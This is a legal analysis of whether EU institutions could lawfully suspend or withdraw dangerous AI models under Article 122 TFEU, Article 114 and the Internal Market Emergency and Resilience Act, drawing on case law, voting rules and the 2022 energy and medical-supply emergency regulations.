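# Could EU emergency powers restrict AI? Article 122 TFEU and the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

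## How the EU gets its powers, and what restricting AI would involve

The European Union has two general legal tools for economic and supply crises. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the treaty that sets out the EU's powers field by field, lets national ministers adopt emergency economic measures without the European Parliament. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2747, has applied since 29 May 2026 and is meant to keep goods, services and people moving across borders in a crisis. Officials who wanted to stop a dangerous AI model quickly in all 27 member states might turn to either. They would want an AI restriction, which here means a binding order that limits, suspends or withdraws the supply, use or training of an AI model or system. Whether the EU could lawfully issue one depends first on how it gets its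 powers.

### Conferral and the choice of legal basis

The EU may act only within the powers that its member states gave it in the treaties, and all other powers stay with the states. This principle, called conferral, is set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the companion to the TFEU. A national parliament, by contrast, can usually legislate on anything its constitution does not forbid.

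The same article limits how the EU uses its powers. Under subsidiarity, the EU acts (outside a few fields reserved to it) only where the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the scale or effects of the action make the EU better placed to do so. Under proportionality, its action must not go beyond what is necessary. Restricting a model that one company offers over the internet in every member state would meet the subsidiarity test fairly easily. Proportionality is more likely to be an obstacle, since anyone who shuts down a whole model has to explain why a narrower order would not have been enough.

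Because of conferral, every EU act needs a legal basis, a treaty article that authorises it. The legal basis also sets the procedure for adopting the act, including how much say each institution has. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces many of them. Ministers from the member state governments vote in the Council, and citizens directly elect the European Parliament. The Court of Justice can annul an act that rests on the wrong legal basis. Member states, the other institutions and a company that receives an order can bring such a case.

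The leading case on the choice of legal basis concerned industrial waste. In 1989 the Council adopted a directive on waste from the titanium dioxide industry under the treaty's environment article, which at that time required it only to consult Parliament. The Commission sued, arguing that the Council should have used the internal market article, which gave Parliament more influence. In 1991 the Court agreed and annulled the directive. According to a summary of the judgment reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the choice must rest on objective factors that a court can review, in particular the measure's aim and content, and not just on an institution's own conviction about its objective. Where an act has two aims, the Court looks for the main one. A regulation labelled economic whose articles all dealt with the safety of AI models would have to pass this test.

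### Procedures and votes

The EU normally makes law through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council can amend it, and it passes only when both agree on the same text. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the EU's main law on AI, took more than three years from proposal to publication. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, the two reached a deal that December, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

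An amending law can go faster. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of the AI Act and postponed others. Parliament backed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and the entry into force to 27 July 2026, 250 days later. That is quick for EU legislation, but too slow to help much in an emergency that unfolds over days.

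The Council usually decides by qualified majority. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* defines this as at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. Under Article 238 TFEU, the first threshold rises to 72% of states when the Council acts without a Commission proposal (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2016). Article 122 measures start from a Commission proposal, so the 55% threshold applies to them.

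States that dislike a measure can stop it in either of two ways. Thirteen states of any size can do it, because only 14 then remain in favour. The 13 smallest hold less than 10% of the EU's people. A smaller group needs population, and at least four members. For votes in 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the EU's population at 452,162,974 and the 65% threshold at 293,905,933. Opponents therefore need more than 158,257,041 people between them. The count for some possible groups runs as follows:

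| States voting against | Combined population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 211,773,445 | No block: only three states |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Malta | 158,152,771 | No block: about 104,000 people short |
| Germany, France, Ireland, Luxembourg | 158,258,605 | Block, by 1,564 people |

Under qualified majority voting, a government that loses the vote is still bound by the result. This makes the procedure attractive in a crisis, but it also means that the choice of legal basis can deprive a member state of its veto.

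An implementing act is a binding act by which the Commission or the Council applies an existing EU law. A court can annul it if it goes further than that law allows. Mańko, in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, contrasts this with measures that the Council adopts directly under Article 122. Those measures have the same legal rank as ordinary legislation, so a court cannot annul them merely because they conflict with, say, the AI Act. The limits on an AI restriction would therefore depend on whether it applied an existing regulation or was based directly on the treaty.

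### Article 114, the internal market basis

Much of the EU's digital law is based on Article 114 TFEU. It lets Parliament and the Council use the ordinary legislative procedure to bring national rules closer together where this helps establish the internal market or make it function. The internal market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Article 114 does not cover taxation, the free movement of persons or the rights of employees. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, an article on the legal bases of EU digital finance law, treats Article 114 as the default choice but stresses that its opening words, "Save where otherwise provided in the Treaties", give priority to a more specific legal basis.

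The AI Act is based on Article 114, with Article 16 TFEU (data protection) added for its rules on certain police uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification. The Digital Omnibus is based on Article 114 alone, and the IMERA uses it as one of three bases. The AI Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, justify the use of Article 114 on the grounds that some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules and that diverging rules would fragment the market. Under recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. The Act does not cover national security.

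The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted that the EU's power to build the internal market can support a ban, within limits. In *Federal Republic of Germany v European Parliament and Council* (2000), it annulled a directive that prohibited nearly all tobacco advertising. Differences between national laws were not enough to justify the directive, which also had to contribute to the working of the internal market. Banning tobacco advertising on ashtrays and parasols, for example, did nothing to help trade in those products. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2005) upheld a regulation on smoke flavourings for food that lets the Commission decide which products may be sold. The Court allowed this because the legislature had laid down detailed rules for each stage of the process and had precisely limited the Commission's powers.

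Together, the two judgments suggest that Parliament and Council could use Article 114 to let the Commission suspend individual AI models, provided that they wrote the conditions into the law beforehand. They have already used the Digital Omnibus to prohibit the supply of AI systems intended to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and of systems that foreseeably generate such content and lack adequate safeguards. A drawback of Article 114 is that Parliament and Council would have to pass the law before the emergency began.

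### What an order could target

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An AI system is the model together with the software that makes it usable. Authorities could intervene at several points between the training run and the user, and who would have to comply can differ from one point to another.

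The EU could forbid the release of an AI system or model. The AI Act regulates "placing on the market", which means making a system or general-purpose AI model available in the EU for the first time, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include an API (a connection through which other software calls the model), a public repository, a cloud service and a copy on a customer's own machines. An order forbidding release would go to the provider, the company that develops the model and markets it under its own name, which would have to cancel the launch or stop offering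 the model. Importers and distributors of AI systems might receive similar orders. The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which aims to return, take out of service or disable a system that business users already have.

If the provider keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, it still controls the model after putting it on the market. An order could require the provider to refuse requests from the EU, close accounts or switch off a single capability, such as writing exploit code. The cloud company that hosts the model could also receive an order. This kind of restriction is the easiest to carry out and reverse, which makes it easier to justify as proportionate. But every hospital or bank that built a product on the model would lose access to it at the same moment. Some users would get around a geographical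 block by disguising their location.

A company may also use a model only internally, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months before release. The order would then require the developer to stop its own staff or automated agents from running it. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the question clause by clause. For AI systems, the text gives fairly good support for coverage, because the Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which is defined to include supply "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing on the market, which in ordinary language suggests supply to customers.

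Pistillo offers two replies. The first reads "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover use in the provider's own business, but he concedes that this erases most of the difference between the two phrases. The second, which is better, is that a model becomes useful inside a company only once engineers have built it into a system, and recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market when the company puts that system into service. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise counts a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential to a product for others. A developer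 whose internal model writes the code for its public services would struggle to argue that this use is inessential. A developer that used a model solely for scientific research would have a stronger case, because Article 2(6) of the Act exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for such research.

An order could also apply earlier, during training, requiring a developer to pause a training run or a data centre operator to stop supplying the computing power. The AI Act gives little help with this, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, reads this exclusion as covering both the initial training of a base model and the later work to improve it. Recital 1 does mention "development" among the Act's subjects, but a recital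 cannot override an article. EU authorities could enforce an order against a data centre in the EU, but they could do little about a training run elsewhere beyond threatening to keep the finished model off the European market.

Model weights that people have already downloaded are the hardest to restrict. A repository can delete the file to stop new downloads from it, but existing copies still work. Whatever legal basis the EU used, an authority would have to find each holder and order them to stop using or delete the model. Companies that run the model in their business count as deployers under the AI Act, but people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not. In recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council accepted that the corrective measures reasonably expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, and gave open-source releases as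 the example.

Gaps in the AI Act do not by themselves limit the EU's powers. A new regulation could define its own targets, including AI training, if its legal basis covered them.

### Four questions for any emergency power

*'Emergency Powers' of the European Union*, an article in the journal *European Papers*, compares who can declare an emergency under each of the treaties' emergency clauses, on what conditions, who then holds special powers and whether those powers may restrict fundamental rights. It also describes how national constitutions limit the duration of a state of emergency. Applying this kind of comparison to orders against AI companies means answering four questions.

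1. What triggers the power? Officials can measure a gas shortage. The case against an AI model may rest on test results, before anyone has come to harm.
2. Who decides? The Council by qualified majority, the Commission by implementing act, and Parliament and Council together differ greatly in speed, and in whom they leave out.
3. What can private parties be ordered to do? A power to request information, or to ask a factory to put certain goods first, is some distance from a power to tell a named company to switch off its product.
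4. How long can it last? A provider can restore a suspended service the day the order lapses. A ban on published weights would have to outlast the copies, and an emergency measure with an end date probably cannot.

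## Article 122: its conditions and how courts have read them

The wording of Article 122 clearly settles only one of those four questions: the Council decides, by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission. The trigger, what the Council may order and how long its measures may last all depend on how one reads a single sentence, Article 122(1). It lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", provided that it acts "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States". The sentence gives an example: "in particular if severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products", notably energy. It opens with a reservation, "Without prejudice to any other procedures provided for in the Treaties". It does not mention emergencies, time limits or private companies.

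Article 122(2) lets the Council grant EU financial assistance to a member state that faces difficulties, or a serious threat of severe ones, because of natural disasters or exceptional occurrences beyond its control. Lawyers disagree about how far the conditions in paragraph 2 also apply to paragraph 1, and the answer affects how early the EU could act against an AI model.

### From unanimity to majority voting

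The clause goes back to the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community. Mańko recounts that Article 103 of that treaty let the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the situation" by unanimous vote and then settle the details in directives by qualified majority. The same procedure covered difficulties in the supply of certain products. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 changed "the situation" to "the economic situation" and made supply difficulties an example of it. It also added financial aid to individual states, to balance a new rule against bailing out governments. The Nice Treaty of 2001 replaced unanimity with qualified majority, and the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, added the words on solidarity and energy.

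The early judgments may be weaker precedents now that the voting rule has changed. When unanimity was required, every government had agreed to the measure, so courts could read the clause broadly without depriving any state of its veto. The wording is nearly the same today, but a majority can now use it to bind a government that voted against the measure. A state outvoted on an AI restriction could argue that rulings from the 1970s should no longer determine how the clause is read.

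The Council used the original clause, Article 103, freely, adopting 137 acts on matters as varied as fisheries, energy and the application of Community law in the former East Germany. It adopted only four under the Maastricht version, three of which repealed older acts. The clause came back into regular use with the crises of the past decade. In 2020 the Council used both paragraphs of Article 122 for SURE, which lent money to states that were protecting jobs during the pandemic. It also used the article to allocate the money in the €750 billion recovery fund, Next Generation EU. Storr and Wallner (2023), in *EU emergency measures in energy law*, count six further regulations responding to the energy crisis.

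### What the courts have decided

There is little case law, and the rulings that bear most directly on paragraph 1 are half a century old. In *Grands Moulins de Paris* (1972), the Court of Justice held that Article 103 gave the Council "a wide power of discretion", because it empowered the Council to act without obliging it to. A year later, in *Balkan-Import-Export* (Case 5/73), an importer disputed charges on farm imports that the Council had introduced under Article 103 when exchange rates began to float in 1971. The treaty had separate provisions on agriculture. The Court accepted Article 103, but only as a temporary basis, and expected the Council to move to another appropriate legal basis later.

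This is a fairly encouraging precedent for an AI restriction. The Court let the Council temporarily use a general economic clause in a field with its own treaty articles and body of law. By analogy, the Council might suspend a model under Article 122(1) while it worked with Parliament on a law under Article 114. But the 1971 charges responded to currency movements, which are plainly economic, whereas a dangerous AI model is an economic problem only through its effects.

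*Pringle* (Case C-370/12, decided in 2012) concerned the treaty in which the euro states created a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism. According to Mańko, the judgment rules out paragraph 1 as a basis for financial assistance to member states and confirms in passing that paragraph 2 is suitable for ad hoc assistance. The Council could therefore use paragraph 2 to help a state pay for the damage from an AI-enabled attack, but a restriction on AI, such as an order that a developer switch off a model, would have to rest on paragraph 1.

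The distinction between the paragraphs is less clear in practice. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposals on Next Generation EU* (2020), the Council Legal Service, which advises the ministers, placed the recovery fund under paragraph 1, even though most of the money would end up with member states. It reasoned that the regulation itself granted no aid to any state and only laid down how EU programmes would use the borrowed funds. The opinion does not bind any court, but it remains the fullest official account of the conditions in paragraph 1.

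National courts can also become involved. The German Federal Constitutional Court examined whether the EU had exceeded its powers by creating the recovery fund, and let the fund stand. A commentary on the ruling, *Acquitted on the benefit of doubt but not proven innocent*, finds that the judges reviewed the fund with considerably more restraint than they had the European Central Bank's asset purchases. They might show less restraint towards a regulation that shut down a service in Germany after the German government had voted against it.

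### The conditions, phrase by phrase

The "economic situation" condition has the least settled meaning. The Council Legal Service looks for severe difficulties in the member states' economic situation that ordinary EU measures cannot address. The German commentator Häde, whom Mańko cites, requires only that the situation be problematic or risk becoming so, but insists that the clause must not call into question the states' basic responsibility for economic policy. On either view, someone has to be able to describe the state of the economy and explain what is wrong with it.

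Nearly everyone agrees that the words on "severe difficulties" in supply are an example and not a requirement, but they differ on what the example implies. The Council Legal Service reads it as setting a threshold, so that other kinds of difficulty must be about as serious. In *The use of Article 122 TFEU* (2023), a study for the European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee, the legal scholar Merijn Chamon emphasises how open-ended the wording is. The example fits AI restrictions poorly because they deliberately reduce supply, whereas in a gas shortage the Council tries to secure more. The Council would have to argue that an AI model endangered the supply of something else, such as electricity or payment services, or rely on the article's general words instead.

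Courts have given legal content to the phrase "spirit of solidarity" in Article 122(1). *Anagnostakis* concerned a proposed citizens' initiative to let a state in severe financial trouble refuse to repay its debts. The EU's General Court held in 2015 that measures under Article 122(1) must be "founded on assistance between the Member States", and the Court of Justice confirmed this in 2017. In a gas crisis, states can easily assist each other, since one with full storage can supply its neighbour. It is harder to see how states would be assisting one another if the EU switched off an AI model in all of them.

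The best answer is probably that states facing little danger give up a useful service to protect those facing more. Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley's *EU Emergency* (2024) offers some support for this. Calleja heads the Commission's Legal Service, though all three wrote in a personal capacity. According to Mańko, the paper treats solidarity as a binding duty to weigh the interests of the member states, the Union and other stakeholders. A cautious drafter would still include some actual assistance, such as a duty on states to share technical staff or to keep each other's essential services running.

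The solidarity condition also limits Article 122 to problems that affect member states. The Council Legal Service considered that the article did not permit direct aid to non-EU countries unless it had direct consequences for the economies of the member states. If an AI model caused serious harm in Asia, the Council could act under Article 122(1) only on the basis of the effects in the EU.

The treaty does not list which measures are "appropriate". The Legal Service requires them to be commensurate with the gravity of the situation and economic in nature. Within those limits, it accepts spending programmes, loan schemes and "even a mere regulatory framework addressing an economic situation". An AI restriction would have to fall into the last category, because it would spend no money. The Council has already used the clause to tax the excess profits of fossil fuel companies, so measures under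 it can apply to private firms.

Readings differ most on the opening reservation, "without prejudice to any other procedures". Advocate General Roemer, who advised the Court in *Balkan*, took it to mean that the provision operates independently of other procedures and in parallel with them. Häde thinks it refers only to other treaty provisions about solidarity. The Council Legal Service reads it as a ban on using Article 122(1) to get around the legal bases meant for normal times. Chamon takes a middle position, under which the Council may adopt a measure that would ordinarily belong under another legal basis, but only if the context makes this necessary, for example because the matter is urgent.

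This condition could decide a case about AI. Parliament and the Council have regulated AI under Article 114 and could amend that law, so the Council would have to explain why they could not do so in time and why existing powers were not enough. Chamon's study concludes that recent uses of Article 122 were legally defensible. According to the European Parliament's abstract, however, it also concludes that the Council pays too little attention to the "without prejudice" clause. Parliament has since gone to court over the 2025 defence loan scheme. It disputes that the conditions of Article 122(1) were met, according to Finabel (2026).

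### Are "significant economic consequences" enough?

The requirement that a measure be economic comes from the clause's place in the treaty, in a chapter headed "Economic policy". Calleja and colleagues accept the requirement, but in their view measures that are not economic in themselves also meet it if they "produce significant economic consequences".

On this view an AI restriction would pass easily. If the EU suspended a model on which thousands of companies had built their products, the economic consequences would quickly be significant. But the same is true of almost any order to a large firm, and of many rules on health, education or policing. If consequences alone were enough, the Council could regulate nearly everything without Parliament, which is difficult to square with the principle of conferral. Similar concerns have arisen outside AI. After the EU considered using Article 122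 for a reparations loan to Ukraine, and then chose other legal bases, Völkerrechtsblog's *Courageous or Naïve about the Reparations Loan for Ukraine?* (2026) described the article's potential reach as "seemingly unlimited".

The view is more plausible as an answer to a narrower question. A measure has to respond to an economic situation, so it matters whether its economic effects improve that situation. Closing down a model to stop a run of fraudulent bank transfers would do so, whereas closing it down to prevent the spread of instructions for making a weapon would mostly impose economic costs for a non-economic benefit. The Court would probably consider this difference when identifying the measure's main aim. The view matters in practice because Calleja's service would advise the Commission on any proposal, but that does not show how the Court would rule.

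### Does Article 122(1) require an emergency?

The Council Legal Service argues that an "emergency rationale" applies to both paragraphs of Article 122. It concedes that paragraph 1, unlike paragraph 2, does not expressly require urgency, but it reads the two together in light of the article's overall purpose. On its reading, the Council needs "a situation of urgency or of exceptionality". That wording gives the Council some room, because a situation can be exceptional without requiring a decision within days. Calleja and colleagues also find an emergency element in *Balkan*, and Cinnirella (2025) places both paragraphs among the treaties' emergency provisions.

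Chamon draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. The drafters wrote crisis conditions into paragraph 2 but not paragraph 1, which suggests that paragraph 1 has none. The words "in particular" confirm that the Council may act in situations other than a severe shortage. The history of the clause gives this reading some support, since it would be surprising if all 137 acts adopted under Article 103 had responded to emergencies. Chamon develops the argument in *The non-emergency economic policy competence in Article 122(1) TFEU* (2024) and concludes that the EU could use the clause to build its own economic policy. Chamon also acknowledges the danger that the Council would gain an unchecked executive power, and proposes safeguards.

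Chamon's reading fits the text better, but *Balkan* and much of the institutions' recent practice support the Legal Service's. For example, when the European Commission proposed the recovery fund, it justified the use of Article 122 by "severe difficulties caused by exceptional occurrences beyond the Member States' control", and most of those words come from paragraph 2. The Legal Service's view is also somewhat more credible because it narrows the powers of the institution it works for. A lawyer planning an AI restriction would be wise to assume that the Court will require an emergency.

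The dispute would matter little in an acute crisis, since the Council would argue that there was an emergency anyway, but it would matter for slower problems. Suppose most European companies had come to depend on two or three AI providers, and the Council wanted to limit that dependence before anything went wrong. The Council could at least try to show that the context required Article 122(1) if Chamon's reading is right, whereas the measure would belong under Article 114 on the Legal Service's reading.

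### Must the measures be temporary?

The Council Legal Service is equally firm that measures under Article 122(1) must be temporary, again relying on *Balkan*. A permanent measure would encroach on the treaties' legal bases for ordinary policy, most of which give Parliament a say.

The Legal Service reads "temporary" broadly, however. It accepted the recovery fund regulation, which had no expiry clause, because deadlines limited the period in which the EU could commit the money. The EU had four years to commit all of it and two years to commit 60% of the grants. Payments would continue well after that, and repayment of the debt much longer. So an AI restriction might not need an end date if its design clearly limited its duration. An order that lasted until the provider had fixed a fault would be harder to defend legally, because nobody could know at the outset when it would end.

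Some scholars thought the recovery fund had already stretched the clause too far. The best-known critics are Leino-Sandberg and Ruffert (*Next Generation EU and its Constitutional Ramifications*, 2022), who, according to Mańko's summary, object to using Article 122 for permanent mechanisms. Even Chamon, who reads the clause broadly, observed on Verfassungsblog (2023) that only one of the six pillars of the fund's main spending programme was strictly about crisis response, so the programme went beyond what a strict reading would allow.

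Chamon nevertheless warns against treating temporariness as a firm rule, noting that the Council has used Article 122(1) for two permanent instruments, one from 2016 on emergency support after disasters and one from 2022 on medical supplies. Calleja and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these with *Balkan*, arguing that a framework may remain in force indefinitely as long as the Council can activate its powers only under certain conditions and for a limited time. This seems the most workable position, and the medical supplies regulation is an example of such a framework.

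### A permanent framework: Regulation 2022/2372

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2372* (2022) is meant to secure vaccines, medicines, protective equipment and other "medical countermeasures" in a health emergency. It rests on Article 122(1) alone and has no end date. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0294/NLE* shows that the Commission proposed it in 2021 and that the Council, even without Parliament's involvement, did not adopt it until 24 October 2022.

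Its powers lie dormant until the institutions have taken several steps:

1. The Commission recognises a public health emergency at EU level, under a separate regulation that Parliament and the Council adopted together.
2. The Commission proposes activation. It should explain the need for each measure, with an analysis of its expected impact, proportionality and cost.
3. The Council adopts an activating regulation, in which it selects the measures that are "appropriate to the economic situation".
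4. The measures apply for up to six months. At least three weeks before they expire, the Commission reports on whether to extend them.
5. The Council may extend them by up to six months at a time, as often as the economic situation justifies it. They end automatically if the Commission declares the health emergency over.

A Council majority could thus keep the powers in force for years despite the six-month limit, provided that the Commission kept proposing extensions and did not end the health emergency. While the powers are in force, a Health Crisis Board with one representative from each member state advises the Commission, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. Parliament can send an observer to the board.

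What the Commission can require of companies is modest:

| Measure | What it involves for a company | Is the company bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The Commission lists crucial products and tracks supply and demand | No |
| Joint purchasing | The Commission negotiates contracts for the states that take part | Only by a contract it signs |
| Licensing | The company licenses its patents and know-how on fair terms | Yes, but only if the Commission financed the product and the company gave up or cannot deliver |
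| Inventory of production | The company reports its capacity, and on request its stocks, within five days | Yes, though the regulation sets no fine |
| Help with supply | The Commission supports new or converted production lines | No; it consults companies and needs the agreement of the states concerned |

The remaining measures concern research and emergency funding. None of them allows the Commission to ban a product, stop a factory or make a company produce something.

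The regulation is therefore a better precedent for the form of an AI emergency law than for its content. Using the same design, the Council could adopt a framework in advance, leave it dormant and activate it for six months if a model got out of control. It would then not have to draft a law from scratch during the crisis. But the medical framework gives the Commission information and purchasing power to increase supplies, so it is not a precedent for ordering a product's withdrawal. It also grew out of COVID-19, and its opening recitals describe what had gone wrong. Drafters of an AI framework would need to cite a comparable experience. Otherwise the framework would look like preparation for a hypothetical crisis, for which the Council Legal Service says that other legal bases exist.

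### Can a threat count as an "economic situation"?

Suppose tests show a widely used model could help people break into bank payment systems, but nobody has yet used it that way. Prices, employment and trade look normal. Would there be an economic situation to which the Council could respond?

The closest discussion, Kurcz's *Health Emergency Response at EU Level* (2025), is about epidemics and examines the medical supplies regulation. Kurcz works at the Commission's health emergency authority, but the views are his own. He points out that activation depends on the gravity of the economic situation, not of the health situation, which is odd for a regulation about vaccines and protective equipment. Countermeasures do most good at the beginning of an outbreak, before the economy has suffered. At that point the Commission may have only historical data, and some measures that would be easy to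 justify two months later may seem unjustified. He concludes that the Commission would have to assess what is likely to happen and show that acting now would keep the economic situation from getting significantly worse. It is unclear whether that will satisfy the Council or a court.

The same difficulty is greater for AI, because when a danger from an AI model is untested, both the harm and its economic effects are forecasts. In an epidemic, officials can at least count infected people and draw on experience of what follows.

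The first argument against acting early is textual. Paragraph 2 expressly covers a state that is seriously threatened with difficulties, while paragraph 1 refers to difficulties that "arise". The Council Legal Service adds that the clause is in principle for "reactive" measures, which address existing difficulties. But it also argues that the two paragraphs must be read together, which is how it finds a requirement of emergency in paragraph 1. If so, it is not obvious why paragraph 2's reference to threats should not carry over as well. On Chamon's reading, the emergency conditions in paragraph 2 do not apply to paragraph 1, but this makes it harder to argue that the reference to threats does.

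There are some precedents for using Article 122 to address future crises. Häde describes the clause as a tool for preventing crises as well as mitigating them. The Council's 2016 regulation on emergency support, which also rests on Article 122(1), applies to "ongoing or potential" disasters, including man-made ones. But it provides only support, and only where a disaster has severe and wide-ranging humanitarian consequences. The Legal Service itself accepted that the recovery fund could pay for preparedness against later waves of COVID-19, because the pandemic was still under way and the preparations addressed difficulties it had already caused.

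That concession may be the most useful one for AI. If criminals had used one model to steal from banks, and tests showed that a rival model could do the same, the Council could treat the rival as a likely next wave of an ongoing crisis. The Council would have a much weaker case for acting against the first model before any theft had occurred.

Even then, a threat can change the economy before it materialises. Banks might disconnect from each other, insurers might stop covering cyberattacks, and depositors might withdraw their money. The Commission could document these reactions as present facts, and the Council could probably act on them under Article 122(1), even if the feared attack never came. If nobody outside a testing laboratory had reacted, the Council would have only a forecast, and the argument that an "economic situation" already existed would be weak.

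The Court would probably give the Council latitude on the forecast. The Legal Service relied on a detailed Commission assessment of the damage from COVID-19, and asked only whether the resulting figures and presumptions looked disproportionate or manifestly unreasonable. The Council would be in a far better position if the Commission published a state-by-state estimate of the likely losses than if it simply attached the test results. An estimate would not help much, however, if the judges concluded that the order's main aim was something other than economic policy. A model that could disrupt payments is therefore a better candidate for Article 122(1) than one that could help someone make a deadly pathogen, although most people would want the EU to act faster on the pathogen risk.

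## The energy regulations of 2022

In 2022 the Council faced an economic situation that was easy to prove. Russia cut its gas deliveries after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and both gas and electricity became very expensive, because gas-fired power plants often determine the price of electricity. Between August and December the Council adopted five regulations under Article 122(1). One capped the revenues of some companies and taxed the profits of others, and another could have blocked trades between willing buyers and sellers. The five regulations are the best available evidence of how far the article lets the Council intervene in private business.

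| Regulation | Proposed (2022) | Adopted (2022) | Who had to act | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/1369, gas demand | 20 July | 5 August (16 days) | Member states | 31 March 2024, after an extension |
| 2022/1854, electricity and windfall profits | 14 September | 6 October (22 days) | Member states, electricity producers, fossil fuel companies | 31 December 2023 |
| 2022/2576, joint gas purchasing | 18 October | 19 December (62 days) | Member states, gas companies | 31 December 2024, after an extension |
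| 2022/2577, renewable energy permits | 9 November | 22 December (43 days) | National permitting authorities | 30 June 2025 for the last rules, after an extension |
| 2022/2578, gas price limit | 22 November | 22 December (30 days) | Exchanges and traders | 31 January 2025, after an extension |

The slowest of these regulations took about two months to adopt, far less than the 250 days for the Digital Omnibus on AI. But the quickest took 16 days, so if an AI emergency unfolded over a weekend, the Council would not have a text in time unless it had adopted a framework beforehand.

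Every regulation had an end date, but the Council extended four of the five. Parliament and the Council then made joint purchasing part of ordinary law in 2024, by adopting a permanent, voluntary version. The Court of Justice expected roughly this sequence in *Balkan*.

### Gas demand and the Union alert

Under the Council of the EU's *Regulation 2022/1369* (2022), each member state had to do its best to use 15% less gas between 1 August 2022 and 31 March 2023 than it had averaged over the same months of the previous five years. If a risk of serious shortage remained, the Council could declare a "Union alert", which would make the 15% cut compulsory.

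According to the recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)361* (2022), the Commission had to consult a group of national gas experts and the regional groups of states that share supply risks before it could propose an alert. The Council would then decide by implementing decision. The Commission had originally wanted to declare the alert itself, but the ministers kept that power, and the recitals refer to the "political nature" of the decision. A similar argument would be likely over AI. The Commission's technical staff would know most about a dangerous model, but governments would probably want to make the final decision on switching off a service that their own hospitals and ministries use.

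The duty to save gas fell on the member states, which could choose their own methods. The EU gave no orders to companies. A Union alert might have forced a government to ration gas to its factories, but the Council never declared one. EU gas consumption fell by about 18% over the winter, but high prices and mild weather also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the regulation. In March 2023, the European Commission published its *Review on the functioning of Regulation (EU) 2022/1369* together with a draft extension, and the Council then extended the scheme for a year.

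Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation in November 2022 (Case C-675/22). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Poland argued that the regulation's main objective was to influence how a state uses energy resources and which sources it chooses, so the Council should have used Article 192(2)(c) TFEU. That article is in the treaty's environment chapter and requires unanimity, which would have given Poland a veto. The argument relies on the same test as the titanium dioxide case, and a government that lost a vote on an AI restriction could make the same argument.

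### The revenue cap and the windfall levy

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/1854* (2022) went further, because two of its three main measures took money from companies.

The first measure concerned electricity use and again bound only the states. Each state had to identify peak hours covering at least 10% of the period from 1 December 2022 to 31 March 2023 (about 290 hours) and cut consumption in those hours by at least 5% on average. Governments could pay companies to use less power, but had to set the payments through open competition.

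The second was the revenue cap. In the European wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price that every producer receives. In 2022 that was often a gas plant, so wind, solar, nuclear and lignite producers earned gas-driven prices without having to buy gas. From 1 December 2022 to 30 June 2023, the cap limited their revenue to €180 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If the market price was €300, a wind farm's excess revenue was €120 per MWh. States could let producers keep a tenth of the excess and had to spend the rest on helping electricity customers.

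The Council set the cap of €180 above the average peak prices that, according to the recitals, investors had expected before the war. The cap therefore still left them more than they had counted on when they built their plants. Gas and hard coal plants were exempt because their fuel costs were too high.

The third measure was a levy on fossil fuel companies, officially a "temporary solidarity contribution". It applied to companies that earned at least 75% of their turnover from extracting or refining fossil fuels or making coke oven products. A company with these taxable profits would have paid as follows:

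1. It earned €80 million, €110 million, €20 million and €190 million in the four fiscal years from 2018 to 2021, an average of €100 million.
2. Adding 20% gives a threshold of €120 million.
3. In 2022 it earned €300 million, so its surplus profit was €180 million.
4. At the minimum rate of 33%, it owed €59.4 million on top of its ordinary corporate tax.

The levy took about a fifth of the company's profit for the year. States could charge a higher rate. They could also keep or introduce a national measure if it had similar aims and rules and raised at least a comparable amount. The reference years included the pandemic, when many oil companies did badly, which lowered the threshold. If the four-year average was negative, the regulation treated it as zero, so the levy applied to the whole profit.

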